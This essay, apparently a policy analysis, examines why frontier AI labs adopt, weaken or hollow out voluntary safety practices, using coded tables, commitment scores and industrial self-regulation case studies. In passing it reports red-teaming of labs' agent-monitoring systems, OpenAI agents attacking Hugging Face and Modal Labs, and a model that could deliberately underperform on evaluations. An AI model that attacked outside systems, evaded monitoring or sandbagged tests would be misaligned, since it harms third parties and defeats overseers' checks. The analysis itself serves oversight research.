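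The link to METR is the weakest part of Bass's argument. METR's list of funders names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list isn't exhaustive, and money from either could reach METR through a pooled fund, but Bass gave no figure for such funding. METR also accepts no fee from labs for its assessments, so it isn't on Anthropic's payroll in any ordinary sense. The links through Schmidt and Tallinn would have better supported a narrower version of his argument.

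Bass's claim that the same people move among these organisations has better support. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile commentary, emphasised that Christiano had been Amodei's housemate and colleague, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed nine years earlier. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Ajeya Cotra, who once led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, is on METR's technical staff. METR's Berkeley office shares a building with other safety groups.

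If these links made METR lenient, its reports on Anthropic should be less critical than those on labs it knows less well. One pair of reports allows a rough check. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and that summer METR and Redwood Research did much the same at OpenAI. METR published both results, reporting several novel vulnerabilities at Anthropic and a number of them at OpenAI. This is some evidence against favouritism, but OpenAI is connected to METR too, and a lenient evaluator can still publish some faults.

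People usually defend the network by saying that few others would pay for this work. Open Philanthropy's 2017 announcement supports this for the early years. In it, Open Philanthropy said it disliked providing too large a share of an organisation's funding, and admitted that this was a bigger problem for its other AI safety grantees than for OpenAI. A safety group that refused the dominant funder's money might not have existed. By 2026 the defence is weaker for METR, which is funded by large foundations and two public bodies.

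Being paid by Anthropic creates a clearer and stronger conflict of interest than receiving a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on labs for revenue might start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour.

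That weaker pressure may act earlier, when groups choose which ideas to develop. An organisation can see without being told that a proposal to halt AI development would hurt a company its funder partly owns. It may never write that proposal, which would then be missing from any record of what labs accepted and refused. However, Coefficient's grantees do warn loudly about AI, and those warnings are half of Bass's complaint.

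### Outsiders who join the labs

Hiring is a more direct tie than funding. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently recruited economists, philosophers and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in such fields. He compared this hiring to the revolving door between regulators and industry, in which incentives can shift too subtly for anyone to notice. It brings labs people who understand outside ideas but leaves the public with fewer critics who can speak freely.

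Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 proposal on readable reasoning, joined OpenAI. In October 2026 the company fired them and a third employee, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, a lab that hires the people who proposed an idea gains their knowledge and also the power to dismiss them.

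### Labs with and without ties

If ties encourage adoption, labs with more ties should adopt the same practices sooner or in a more demanding form. The table covers two such practices, publishing a frontier safety policy and cooperating with METR.

| Lab | Ties to safety funders and their grantees | First frontier safety policy | Cooperation with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moskovitz and Tallinn invested; Karnofsky on staff | September 2023 | Tests of models since 2023; reviews of its risk reports |
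| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy grant; Karnofsky on board until 2021 | December 2023 | Tests of models since 2023; inquiry into the Hugging Face attack |
| Google DeepMind | Tallinn an early investor in DeepMind | May 2024 | Access to internal models, 2026 |
| Meta | Moskovitz co-founded Facebook | February 2025 | Access to internal models, 2026 |
| Amazon | None known | February 2025 | Pilot risk assessment |
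| xAI | Adviser from a grantee, the Center for AI Safety | February 2025 (draft) | Access and tokens, but no joint evaluation published |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | None known | None on METR's December 2025 list | None; METR tested their models alone |

The labs with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy published safety frameworks first, as the claim predicts. Meta, Amazon and xAI, which have little or no connection to it, all published theirs in the month of the French summit, the deadline they had accepted at Seoul nine months earlier. Ties may explain which labs started, but the government-organised pledge at Seoul better explains how the practice spread.

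Differences in how closely labs work with METR are more suggestive, since OpenAI and Anthropic are still its only partners in testing particular models. In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and so far METR is the only evaluator with that level of access. Trust should matter most in such close cooperation, because a lab that admits evaluators risks exposing its secrets. But METR wanted to study the most capable models, which in 2023 came largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the pattern partly reflects METR's choices.

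Labs with weaker ties have since opened up as well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to non-public information about how they used them, for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Government testing ranked the labs' openness differently again, since Google DeepMind kept its promise to the British institute while OpenAI's record was still uncertain. If Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat had made OpenAI more open in general, that should have shown in government testing.

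xAI is a further difficulty for the claim. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised the company since its launch in 2023, and Open Philanthropy has funded his organisation. xAI nevertheless wrote its policy late and received an F from the Future of Life Institute in 2026. The Chinese labs, which have no known ties, fit the claim better, but they also answer to a different government and work in another language, and either difference could account for their absence.

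Ties have not stopped labs from dropping practices they had adopted either. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, when its links to the people behind scaling policies were as strong as ever. Nor has a shared funder led a lab to accept a proposal that threatened its business. MIRI and OpenAI received grants from the same funder in the same year. MIRI later called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, but OpenAI continued developing it.

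## Whether the four features predict uptake

Labs adopted most of the practices described so far. Those cases alone can't show which features lead to adoption, because refused proposals may have had the same features. For example, if the refused proposals would have won labs as much public credit as the adopted ones did, credit doesn't explain why labs adopted some and refused others.

### What a list of successes leaves out

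*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) found this mistake in research on economic growth. Scholars trying to explain why some poor countries had grown quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had suppressed or co-opted organised labour, and many scholars concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly on average.

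She also found a less obvious form of the mistake. Repression did go with growth among East Asian countries alone, but East Asia had grown unusually fast, so studying only that region was close to studying only successes. Someone who collects AI safety ideas from METR's publications would have a similar problem, because METR designs its proposals so that labs will accept them.

A list made before the outcomes were known is a better source. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023 on 50 statements about what leading labs should do. They invited 92 people, and 51 responded, about half of them lab employees. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average was 1.39, and a majority supported every statement but one.

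Expert approval is a poor guide to uptake. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey gave a score of 1.7 to having a significant fraction of a lab's employees work on safety rather than capabilities, which no leading lab has firmly promised. They gave only 0.9 to notifying a government before deploying a powerful model, and lab employees gave it 0.5, but several labs later agreed to let governments test their models before release. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. They also took some of the statements from what labs already did or planned, so the list isn't neutral.

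### Twelve proposals

The table below covers twelve proposals, several of them from the survey. A proposal counts as adopted if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had at least a published policy on it that was still in force in late 2026. The codes follow four rules, applied to what people knew before the labs decided.

- Low cost: the proposal would not, at the time, have delayed a release, exposed secrets, taken much money or removed a decision from the lab.
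- Reputation: outsiders could have seen the lab adopt it and would probably have approved.
- Regulation: officials or legislators were already asking for it, or for something it would help a lab to satisfy.
- Ties: its proposers shared a funder, an employer or a household with people at one of the three labs.

| Proposal | Low cost | Reputation | Regulation | Ties | Best grade still held by a leading lab |
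|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published policy |
| Outside testing before release | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Working practice |
| Government testing agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Working practice |
| Published whistleblowing policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Published policy |
| Readable reasoning, tested and reported | Yes | No | No | Yes | Working practice |
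| Embedded evaluators | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Working practice |
| Internal audit team | Yes | No | No | Yes | Pledge |
| Binding unilateral pause | No | Yes | No | Yes | None (dropped or weakened) |
| Fixed share of resources for safety | No | Yes | No | Yes | None (pledge lapsed) |
| Legal protection for independent testers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None in general form |
| Outside veto over release | No | Yes | No | No | None |
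| Windfall clause | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |

Outside testing is coded "no" for low cost because a thorough test before launch takes time, though labs later accepted looser versions. Government testing is coded "yes" because labs could submit a model with little change to their routine. Embedded evaluators most clearly required labs to share secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) asked for outside assessors with "deep, secure access to non-public information".

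Reputation gets "yes" ten times because almost any public safety promise could win a lab some credit. The exceptions are readable reasoning, which few people outside the field understand, and an internal audit team, which works out of sight. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Schuett's case for using internal audit to check whether labs keep their own commitments, since the high cost of pausing tempts them to comply only superficially. According to the 2023 survey, the EU's draft AI Act did not mention internal audit in its article on risk management, so internal audit gets "no" for regulation.

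Whistleblowing policies get a "yes" on regulation because California's 2024 and 2025 bills both protected whistleblowers. Legal protection for testers also gets a "yes" because companies pledged to the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The evidence for embedded evaluators is a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly independent audits.

The codes for ties are based mostly on links described in the previous section, such as METR's. The survey came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a grantee of Open Philanthropy. The windfall clause came from the same network. It asks a lab to commit to giving away a share of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Government testing is coded "no" for ties, although a former Anthropic employee, Collin Burns,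 directed the American testing body in 2026 until he was reportedly pushed out after four days.

Three of the failures came closer to adoption than "none" suggests. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and removed that promise in 2026, citing collective action problems. OpenAI said in July 2023 that it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but dissolved the team the following year. The US government has imposed a form of outside veto that no lab offered. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration's export controls led to two Anthropic models being suspended for several weeks, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

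For two practices, the order of events means the codes apply better to the labs that followed than to the first adopter. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before the White House asked for outside testing, and Anthropic published its safety policy before METR described the general idea.

### Counting the results

Half of the twelve proposals were adopted, so random guessing would be right about six times. The next table shows how often each feature appeared in adopted and refused proposals, and how many outcomes would have been guessed correctly by predicting adoption only when the feature was present.

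| Feature | Present in adopted (of 6) | Present in refused (of 6) | Correct guesses (of 12) | Correct after changing two codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Reputation | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Regulation | 5 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Ties | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Reputation and ties don't distinguish the adopted proposals from the refused ones, though ties may still affect which lab moves first or how much access it grants. Low cost predicts adoption slightly better than chance, and only regulation looks like a useful predictor.

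The last column reverses the two codes easiest to dispute. One is regulation for embedded evaluators. California's legislature removed the audit requirement before it passed SB 53, so a stricter coder would say that no law required auditors when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared. The other is the cost of the windfall clause, which is zero today but would be very large if the profits arrived. These changes shrink regulation's lead over cost from three correct guesses to one.

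The windfall clause also shows that a rating for low cost depends on how we treat distant costs. A safety policy gets "yes" for low cost partly because its strictest conditions seemed far off in 2023, and by the same reasoning the windfall clause is low-cost too. But labs adopted safety policies and ignored the clause, so a remote cost isn't enough to get an idea adopted. The cost rises as the condition gets closer, which may be why labs weakened their promises to pause.

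Even the result for regulation could be luck. If its six "yes" codes had been assigned at random, at least five would have fallen on adopted proposals about 4 percent of the time. With four features, the chance that at least one would match adoption this closely is about 15 percent, assuming that the features are independent and evenly split between "yes" and "no". The proposals also aren't independent cases, since three of the twelve are forms of outside scrutiny that some of the same people promoted.

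A deeper problem is that the regulation code may partly record what labs were already willing to do, rather than what caused them to act, because officials who negotiate voluntary pledges tend to ask for what companies will accept.

The spread of government testing is better evidence that regulation matters. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration might require clearance for new models. The labs had presumably been negotiating for more than a day, but may have known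 which way policy was moving. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements in 2024, also renegotiated them.

### Promises made at the White House

The table treats a practice as adopted or not, though a company can promise something and then do little about it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how far the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and 2024 had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, most of them close to the original wording, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published material showed that it had met that indicator, and 0 otherwise.

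Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. If the 48 codes for the twelve proposals are equally debatable, a second coder would dispute about twelve of them.

The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which signed last, scored 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41.

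The commitments also differed greatly from one another. The scores in the table below come from the study, and the last two columns are rough judgements about each promise.

| Commitment | Average score | Costly to fulfil | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Somewhat | Yes |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | Little | Yes |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Somewhat | Partly |
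| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Somewhat | Partly |
| Internal and external red-teaming | 35% | Yes | Partly |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Somewhat | Yes |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Little | Yes |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Yes | No |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them is expensive, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help an attacker. The promise to protect weights, which received the lowest score, is therefore also the most expensive and the hardest to observe. Ten companies scored zero on it. The study's abstract gives a lower average, 17 percent, than the detailed scores do. The gap would be explained if the abstract counted Palantir as zero, since the detailed scores give it full marks.

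A practice that outsiders can't see can score low for two reasons. A company may neglect it because nobody will notice, or may carry it out but publish nothing and still score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, and their data can't distinguish the two cases. They also doubted that every promise suited every signatory, since some companies that promised to protect model weights hardly develop models.

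The top score, for marking audio and images, is inflated because many companies got full marks for having no products that made any. The eight companies that did have such products averaged 84 percent, still the highest of any commitment. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the same industry standard for labelling such material, which would have spread the work and made a company less likely to lose out by labelling alone.

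Rewards for outsiders don't fit the pattern. A reward scheme is fairly cheap and companies have good reason to advertise one, yet half of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues linked this to earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that companies' protections for outside researchers were unclear and uneven, so a researcher who probes a model may fear legal action. Companies may be reluctant to invite criticism they can't control, and counting only money and time misses that reluctance.

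All 16 companies signed the same or nearly the same text, so features of the proposals can't explain the differences between companies. The same is true of the Seoul pledge to publish a safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of the pledge's twenty signatories that had published no policy by December 2025, including Mistral and three Chinese developers. Among the others, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on devices. A prediction about uptake needs to specify the companies as well as the practice.

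### Other explanations

In the table of twelve, readable reasoning and the internal audit team have identical codes, yet one became a working practice and the other is only a pledge. Government testing, whistleblowing policies and legal protection for testers also share one set of codes, but the last was not adopted. Something outside the four features must explain these differences.

Usefulness to the product is a good candidate for predicting uptake. A lab that can read its model's reasoning can also see why the model fails at a customer's task. The White House scores allow a closer comparison, where all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five reported safety evaluations. Both kinds of report are public, though a company must pay for an evaluation before it can report one.

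If we added a column for usefulness, outside testing, government testing, readable reasoning and embedded evaluators would get "yes", because each can expose faults that customers or attackers would otherwise find later. So would legal protection for testers, which brings in free reports of flaws. That gives nine correct guesses out of twelve, as many as regulation gets once the disputed codes are changed. The comparison somewhat overstates how well usefulness predicts uptake, because a practice's commercial value is easy to see once a lab has adopted it.

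A public incident can change a lab's behaviour much faster than any of the four features. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July 2026, Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, and he later told a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

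Incidents explain when labs adopt practices better than which ones they adopt. The Hugging Face attack helps explain OpenAI's sudden spending on monitoring, and the exit-agreement scandal helps explain its whistleblowing policy. But no comparable incident preceded the safety policies of 2023 or the government testing agreements of May 2026. After the attack, OpenAI gave evaluators access and widened its monitoring, both of which it had already begun in some form, but it did not offer outsiders a veto. An incident may lead a lab to do more of what it was already doing.

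The best-known example of **staff pressure** is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed it within a day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the development of automated AI research if that ever became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with someone outside the labs to support it.

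The signatories included Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The letter was hardly staff pressure on managers, since managers signed it too. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Endorsement is the lowest grade of uptake, and the proposal assigned the main task to someone other than OpenAI.

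The letter also fits the earlier argument about relative cost, since experts told Nolan that labs wanted neutral rules that bound everyone at once. Rost makes the corresponding point about existing promises, arguing that when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

Letters from staff to their own employers are a better test of staff influence. *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that in 2024 current and former employees of both companies asked for protection from retaliation when they raised concerns. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy that October, but Google DeepMind had not done so by mid-2026. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. According to TechRadar's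 *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were then reportedly negotiating to take on the work that Anthropic had refused. Pressure from staff seems to work best when the public is already angry and the request asks little of the company.

**Legal liability** can't explain most of the adoptions in the table, because the wrongful-death suits and California's case against OpenAI came after nearly all of them. It may explain some refusals, since a lab that promises not to sue independent testers gives up a legal remedy, and an internal auditor's report on a failure could become evidence against the company. As the suits progress, liability could also push labs to adopt safety practices, because a company that ignored a well-known precaution is easier to blame.

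### A forecast that could fail

Anyone who codes the features after learning what the labs did can unknowingly adjust the codes to fit. Researchers can prevent this by registering a forecast, which means publishing the codes, the predictions and the rules for judging them before the outcomes exist.

The 2023 survey is a ready source of proposals, because its respondents suggested 50 practices beyond its own 50 statements. A researcher could remove those that a leading lab had already adopted and draw 24 of the rest at random. Two people would then code each practice independently, using only documents from before a fixed date, and publish every disagreement. A third person who had not seen the codes would grade uptake at the end of 2028. Practices that a law had made compulsory by then, for example New York's RAISE Act, should be counted separately, because obeying a law isn't voluntary uptake.

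The forecast should give probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of adoption to every proposal that officials are asking for and 20 percent to the rest. A common penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with adoption counted as 1 and refusal as 0. The penalty is then 0.04 for a correct call and 0.64 for a wrong one. Saying 50 percent every time gives a penalty of 0.25 per proposal, so with 24 proposals the forecaster needs at least 16 correct calls to do better. If most proposals turn out to be refused, as seems likely for a random draw, the forecast should also have to beat someone who predicts refusal every time.

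Competing forecasts would be more informative than one. The researcher could register predictions from all four features together, from regulation alone and from usefulness to the product, then compare them on the proposals where they differ. A government register of large training runs, which scored 1.1 in the survey, might attract official interest while doing nothing for a lab's customers. If labs joined one voluntarily, that would favour regulation over usefulness as a predictor. Legal protection for testers would test the cost feature, since it has remained low-cost but labs have not adopted it. If labs still decline to offer it by the end of 2028, the measure of cost, which counts money, time and secrets, will have left out whatever they dislike about it.

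## What it means for a practice to be hollowed out

A practice that works when a lab adopts it can become much less effective over the years while keeping the same name. A count of adopted practices won't show this change, because the lab still has the policy or team that counted as adoption.

### Form and function

A practice's form is what outsiders can see of it, such as a document, a job title or a date in the calendar. Its function is the effect its proposers wanted. In a factory fire drill, the form is the alarm, the walk to the car park and the signed log, and the function is to get people out quickly in a real fire.

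Suppose the factory's drills are a surprise at first, and a safety officer times them and makes managers clear any blocked exit. Later the managers move the drills to the lunch hour, when few people are at work, and the officer stops timing them. The alarm still rings every month and somebody still signs the log, but nobody learns from the drills whether people could escape. The managers have hollowed out the practice, which has kept its name and visible form but lost most of its function.

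The fair way to judge whether a practice has been hollowed out is to compare it with what its proposers originally wrote and with how well it worked when it was new. Any practice can look hollowed out if critics credit it with a grander purpose than its proposers had.

A practice can also be weak without having been hollowed out, for example because the company diluted the idea before accepting it. If the proposers wanted surprise drills and the company agreed only to announced ones, the drills may still do everything the company promised. The companies that agreed at Seoul to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" accepted a diluted idea.

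Or the company may write a policy and not follow it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them, and then keep those structures apart from daily work, partly by avoiding close inspection. Sociologists call this gap decoupling. In the factory, the log would record monthly drills that nobody held. Decoupling describes the gap at one moment, however it opened. Hollowing out is one way it can open, but a practice that the company never carried out wasn't hollowed out, because it had no function to lose.

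*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which people carry out the practice faithfully but it has little to do with the goal. The factory might hold every drill when its real danger is an explosion that would leave no time to walk out. An AI lab could be in the same position if it ran every test its policy required on a model that could deliberately underperform. That lab would need a better test rather than stricter enforcement, because its staff would already be following the policy.

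Honest revision is the hardest thing to tell apart from hollowing out. A company may learn that fire drills do little good and spend the money on sprinklers instead. If it announces the change, gives its reasons and stops claiming credit for the drills, outsiders can judge the new arrangement. They may think it worse, but the company hasn't hidden the loss by keeping up the appearance of drills. Labs often revise their safety policies and usually keep the same title, so a reader has to compare versions to see what was removed.

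### Three tests

Three tests help to show whether a practice still works, or whether anyone would know if it had stopped.

The most direct test of whether a practice has been hollowed out is whether it has changed a decision, the highest of the five grades of uptake. But a good practice may rarely have a visible effect. Suppose a sound evaluation would stop one release in ten. The chance that it stops none of the first five is 59 percent (0.9<sup>5</sup>), so five releases without a stop are almost no evidence that the evaluation is hollow. The chance that it stops none of the first thirty is about 4 percent, so by then there is some reason to doubt it. A practice can also work by deterrence, as when engineers fix a fault because they know a test is coming. An investigator should therefore ask what staff did to prepare for the test as well as what happened afterwards.

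Another test is whether an outsider could see the practice fail. It is much easier to see that a fire drill took place than to see that it failed, which requires a standard the company set in advance, such as everyone out within four minutes, and evidence the company can't hand-pick. Many safety documents describe a process in detail but don't state what result would count as failure.

The last test is who can change the practice. If the managers it burdens can change it alone and without notice, it will last only as long as they want it to. Requiring them to publish and explain changes, or to get consent from a board or regulator, makes it harder to weaken the practice quietly. But in a field that moves quickly, a rule that nobody can change may keep requiring tests that no longer measure anything.

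A practice that passes the first test works at least some of the time. The other two tests measure how easily it could be hollowed out. Conscientious staff may run an excellent programme that no outsider can inspect and that one executive could cancel, but if they leave, it could decay without anyone outside noticing.

### The argument that practices decay

The previous sections give some reason to expect hollowing. The argument has four premises:

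1. Labs' motives for adopting a practice reward its visible form.
2. The function costs more than the form alone.
3. Outsiders can't tell whether the function is still there.
4. Nothing else sustains the function.

If all four are true, a lab gets the same reward whether or not the practice works, and saves money by letting it stop working. The practice therefore continues in form but gradually stops working. Managers can cause this without intending to deceive anyone, for example by cutting a week from testing under pressure, and then another.

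A little algebra shows how much depends on each premise. Let F be the extra cost of keeping the function, S the benefit of the function to the lab itself, p the chance that outsiders discover its absence, and P what the lab would then lose. The lab does better by keeping the function when

S + pP > F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is 6, S is 3 and P is 10. The lab should keep the function only if the chance of discovery is above 30 percent. If a court could add a fine of 20, P would be 30 and the threshold would fall to 10 percent. If the function were worth 7 to the lab, it would keep the practice working even if no outsider looked.

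The first premise is weakest when the audience wants the practice to work and can check whether it does. Staff can see whether a test is serious. A lab preparing for a law that demands evidence has a reason to make its practice work, and the record so far better supports the view that labs adopt practices to prepare for laws than to forestall them. But a law can also reward form if officials only check that a document exists. Voters seem to reward form too, since shallow voluntary measures reduced support for strict rules almost as much as deep ones in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

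One objection to the second premise is that pretending also costs money. A company that keeps up an empty practice still pays for the documents and meetings, and risks a former employee describing them in court. Once a lab has built a good test, running it again may cost little. This objection is sound most of the time, but it is weaker when an evaluation produces an unwelcome result. Running the evaluation is fairly cheap, while acting on the result may force a lab to delay a launch. A practice can therefore appear healthy for years because the lab has not yet had to act on such a result.

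Some outsiders can tell when a practice has been hollowed out, which counts against the third premise. Researchers have exposed several empty programmes in other industries by measuring their results. But they needed data that companies would not have published by choice, and they often finished long after the programme began. Outside inspection does more to sustain a practice if it can happen every month than if it can happen only after ten years.

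The fourth premise faces the most serious objections. A company that adopts a practice usually hires people to run it. They have expertise, professional standards and a personal stake in the work, and they defend it inside the company. In this way, a practice adopted for show can come to serve a real purpose. But these people are partly interested in keeping the practice going, which isn't the same as making it effective. A team may accept weaker tests to avoid being closed down, and managers can close it anyway, as OpenAI did with the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power.

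Public promises can also bind a company more tightly than it intended. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert argue this in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), a study of banks that had signed the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of large construction projects. When a bank announces high standards, campaigners and its own staff can quote them against it, and it may gradually start to meet them to avoid looking hypocritical. The study's evidence is about how people talked about the standard, so it can't show how much the projects improved. This pressure also depends on people remembering the promise. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it still came first on the best-known safety scorecard.

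Since each premise is only partly true, the argument doesn't show that every practice will decay. By this argument, the practices most at risk are those that outsiders can see exist but can't easily inspect, that are expensive when they matter, and that lack strong defenders inside the company. A lab's promise about how it will treat models it uses only internally has most of these features.

### An industry code without penalties

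Chemical companies are the best-known test. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that the public and government thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. The chemical industry was a clear example. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, after disasters such as the one at Bhopal in India. In October 1989 its trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices.

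The codes required companies to have procedures, but let them choose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law required factories to file. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size in each branch of the industry would normally release, and counted a factory as dirty for its type if it released more.

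Dirty firms were more likely to join than clean ones. So were large firms, well-known firms and those in the most polluting branches, which all had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Members improved no faster than other firms, and by some estimates more slowly. The slower rate was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, so the evidence that membership did harm is weak, but there is stronger evidence that it did no good.

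After 1990, firms outside the programme increased their yearly rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, and members increased theirs by about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have directed public attention to the firms that hadn't joined, and that it could serve as a "smoke screen". A shared code makes members look alike, so outsiders lose what they could have learned from seeing each firm respond to public pressure in its own way. Any member can also cite the code after an accident as proof of care.

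The study measured emissions but not everything the codes covered, such as preparations for emergencies, and members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms. On this measure, Responsible Care looks empty from the start rather than hollowed out in the strict sense, because there's no sign that it ever made members cut emissions faster. Its membership didn't get worse either. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms to join after 1990 or of clean firms to leave.

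The programme later became stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry answered Lenox's criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. Nick Basta, a columnist for the trade magazine Chemical Processing, accepted that the programme might have begun as a way to head off regulation, but called its later evolution "remarkable" because it had made compliance and auditing compulsory. Neither source offers evidence that auditing reduced pollution. Still, a practice can gain the means of enforcement after years without them, which we would not expect from the argument from the four premises.

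### Inspection and the power to punish

Economists who doubt that voluntary codes work point to three problems, all of which Lenox (2004) discusses in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The worst companies may join to hide among better ones, members may shirk once they are in, and companies may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it. A code that cannot check or punish its members has little protection against any of these problems.

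Self-regulation worked better in the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island, its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox drew on research by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry was small, regulation limited competition between its members, and a government agency with the power to close plants backed the private inspectors. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be unbiased and close enough to know what is going on.

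Keeping a practice from being hollowed out may not take penalties as severe as a shutdown. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, prescribes procedures and sets no limits on pollution, like Responsible Care, but a company has to satisfy an outside auditor to get a certificate. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared several thousand American facilities and found that those with a certificate spent less time in breach of clean air rules. The auditors didn't have to publish what they found, so even fairly weak inspection seems to have helped. Companies that expect to pass an audit are more likely to ask for one, which may explain some of the difference, although Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for it.

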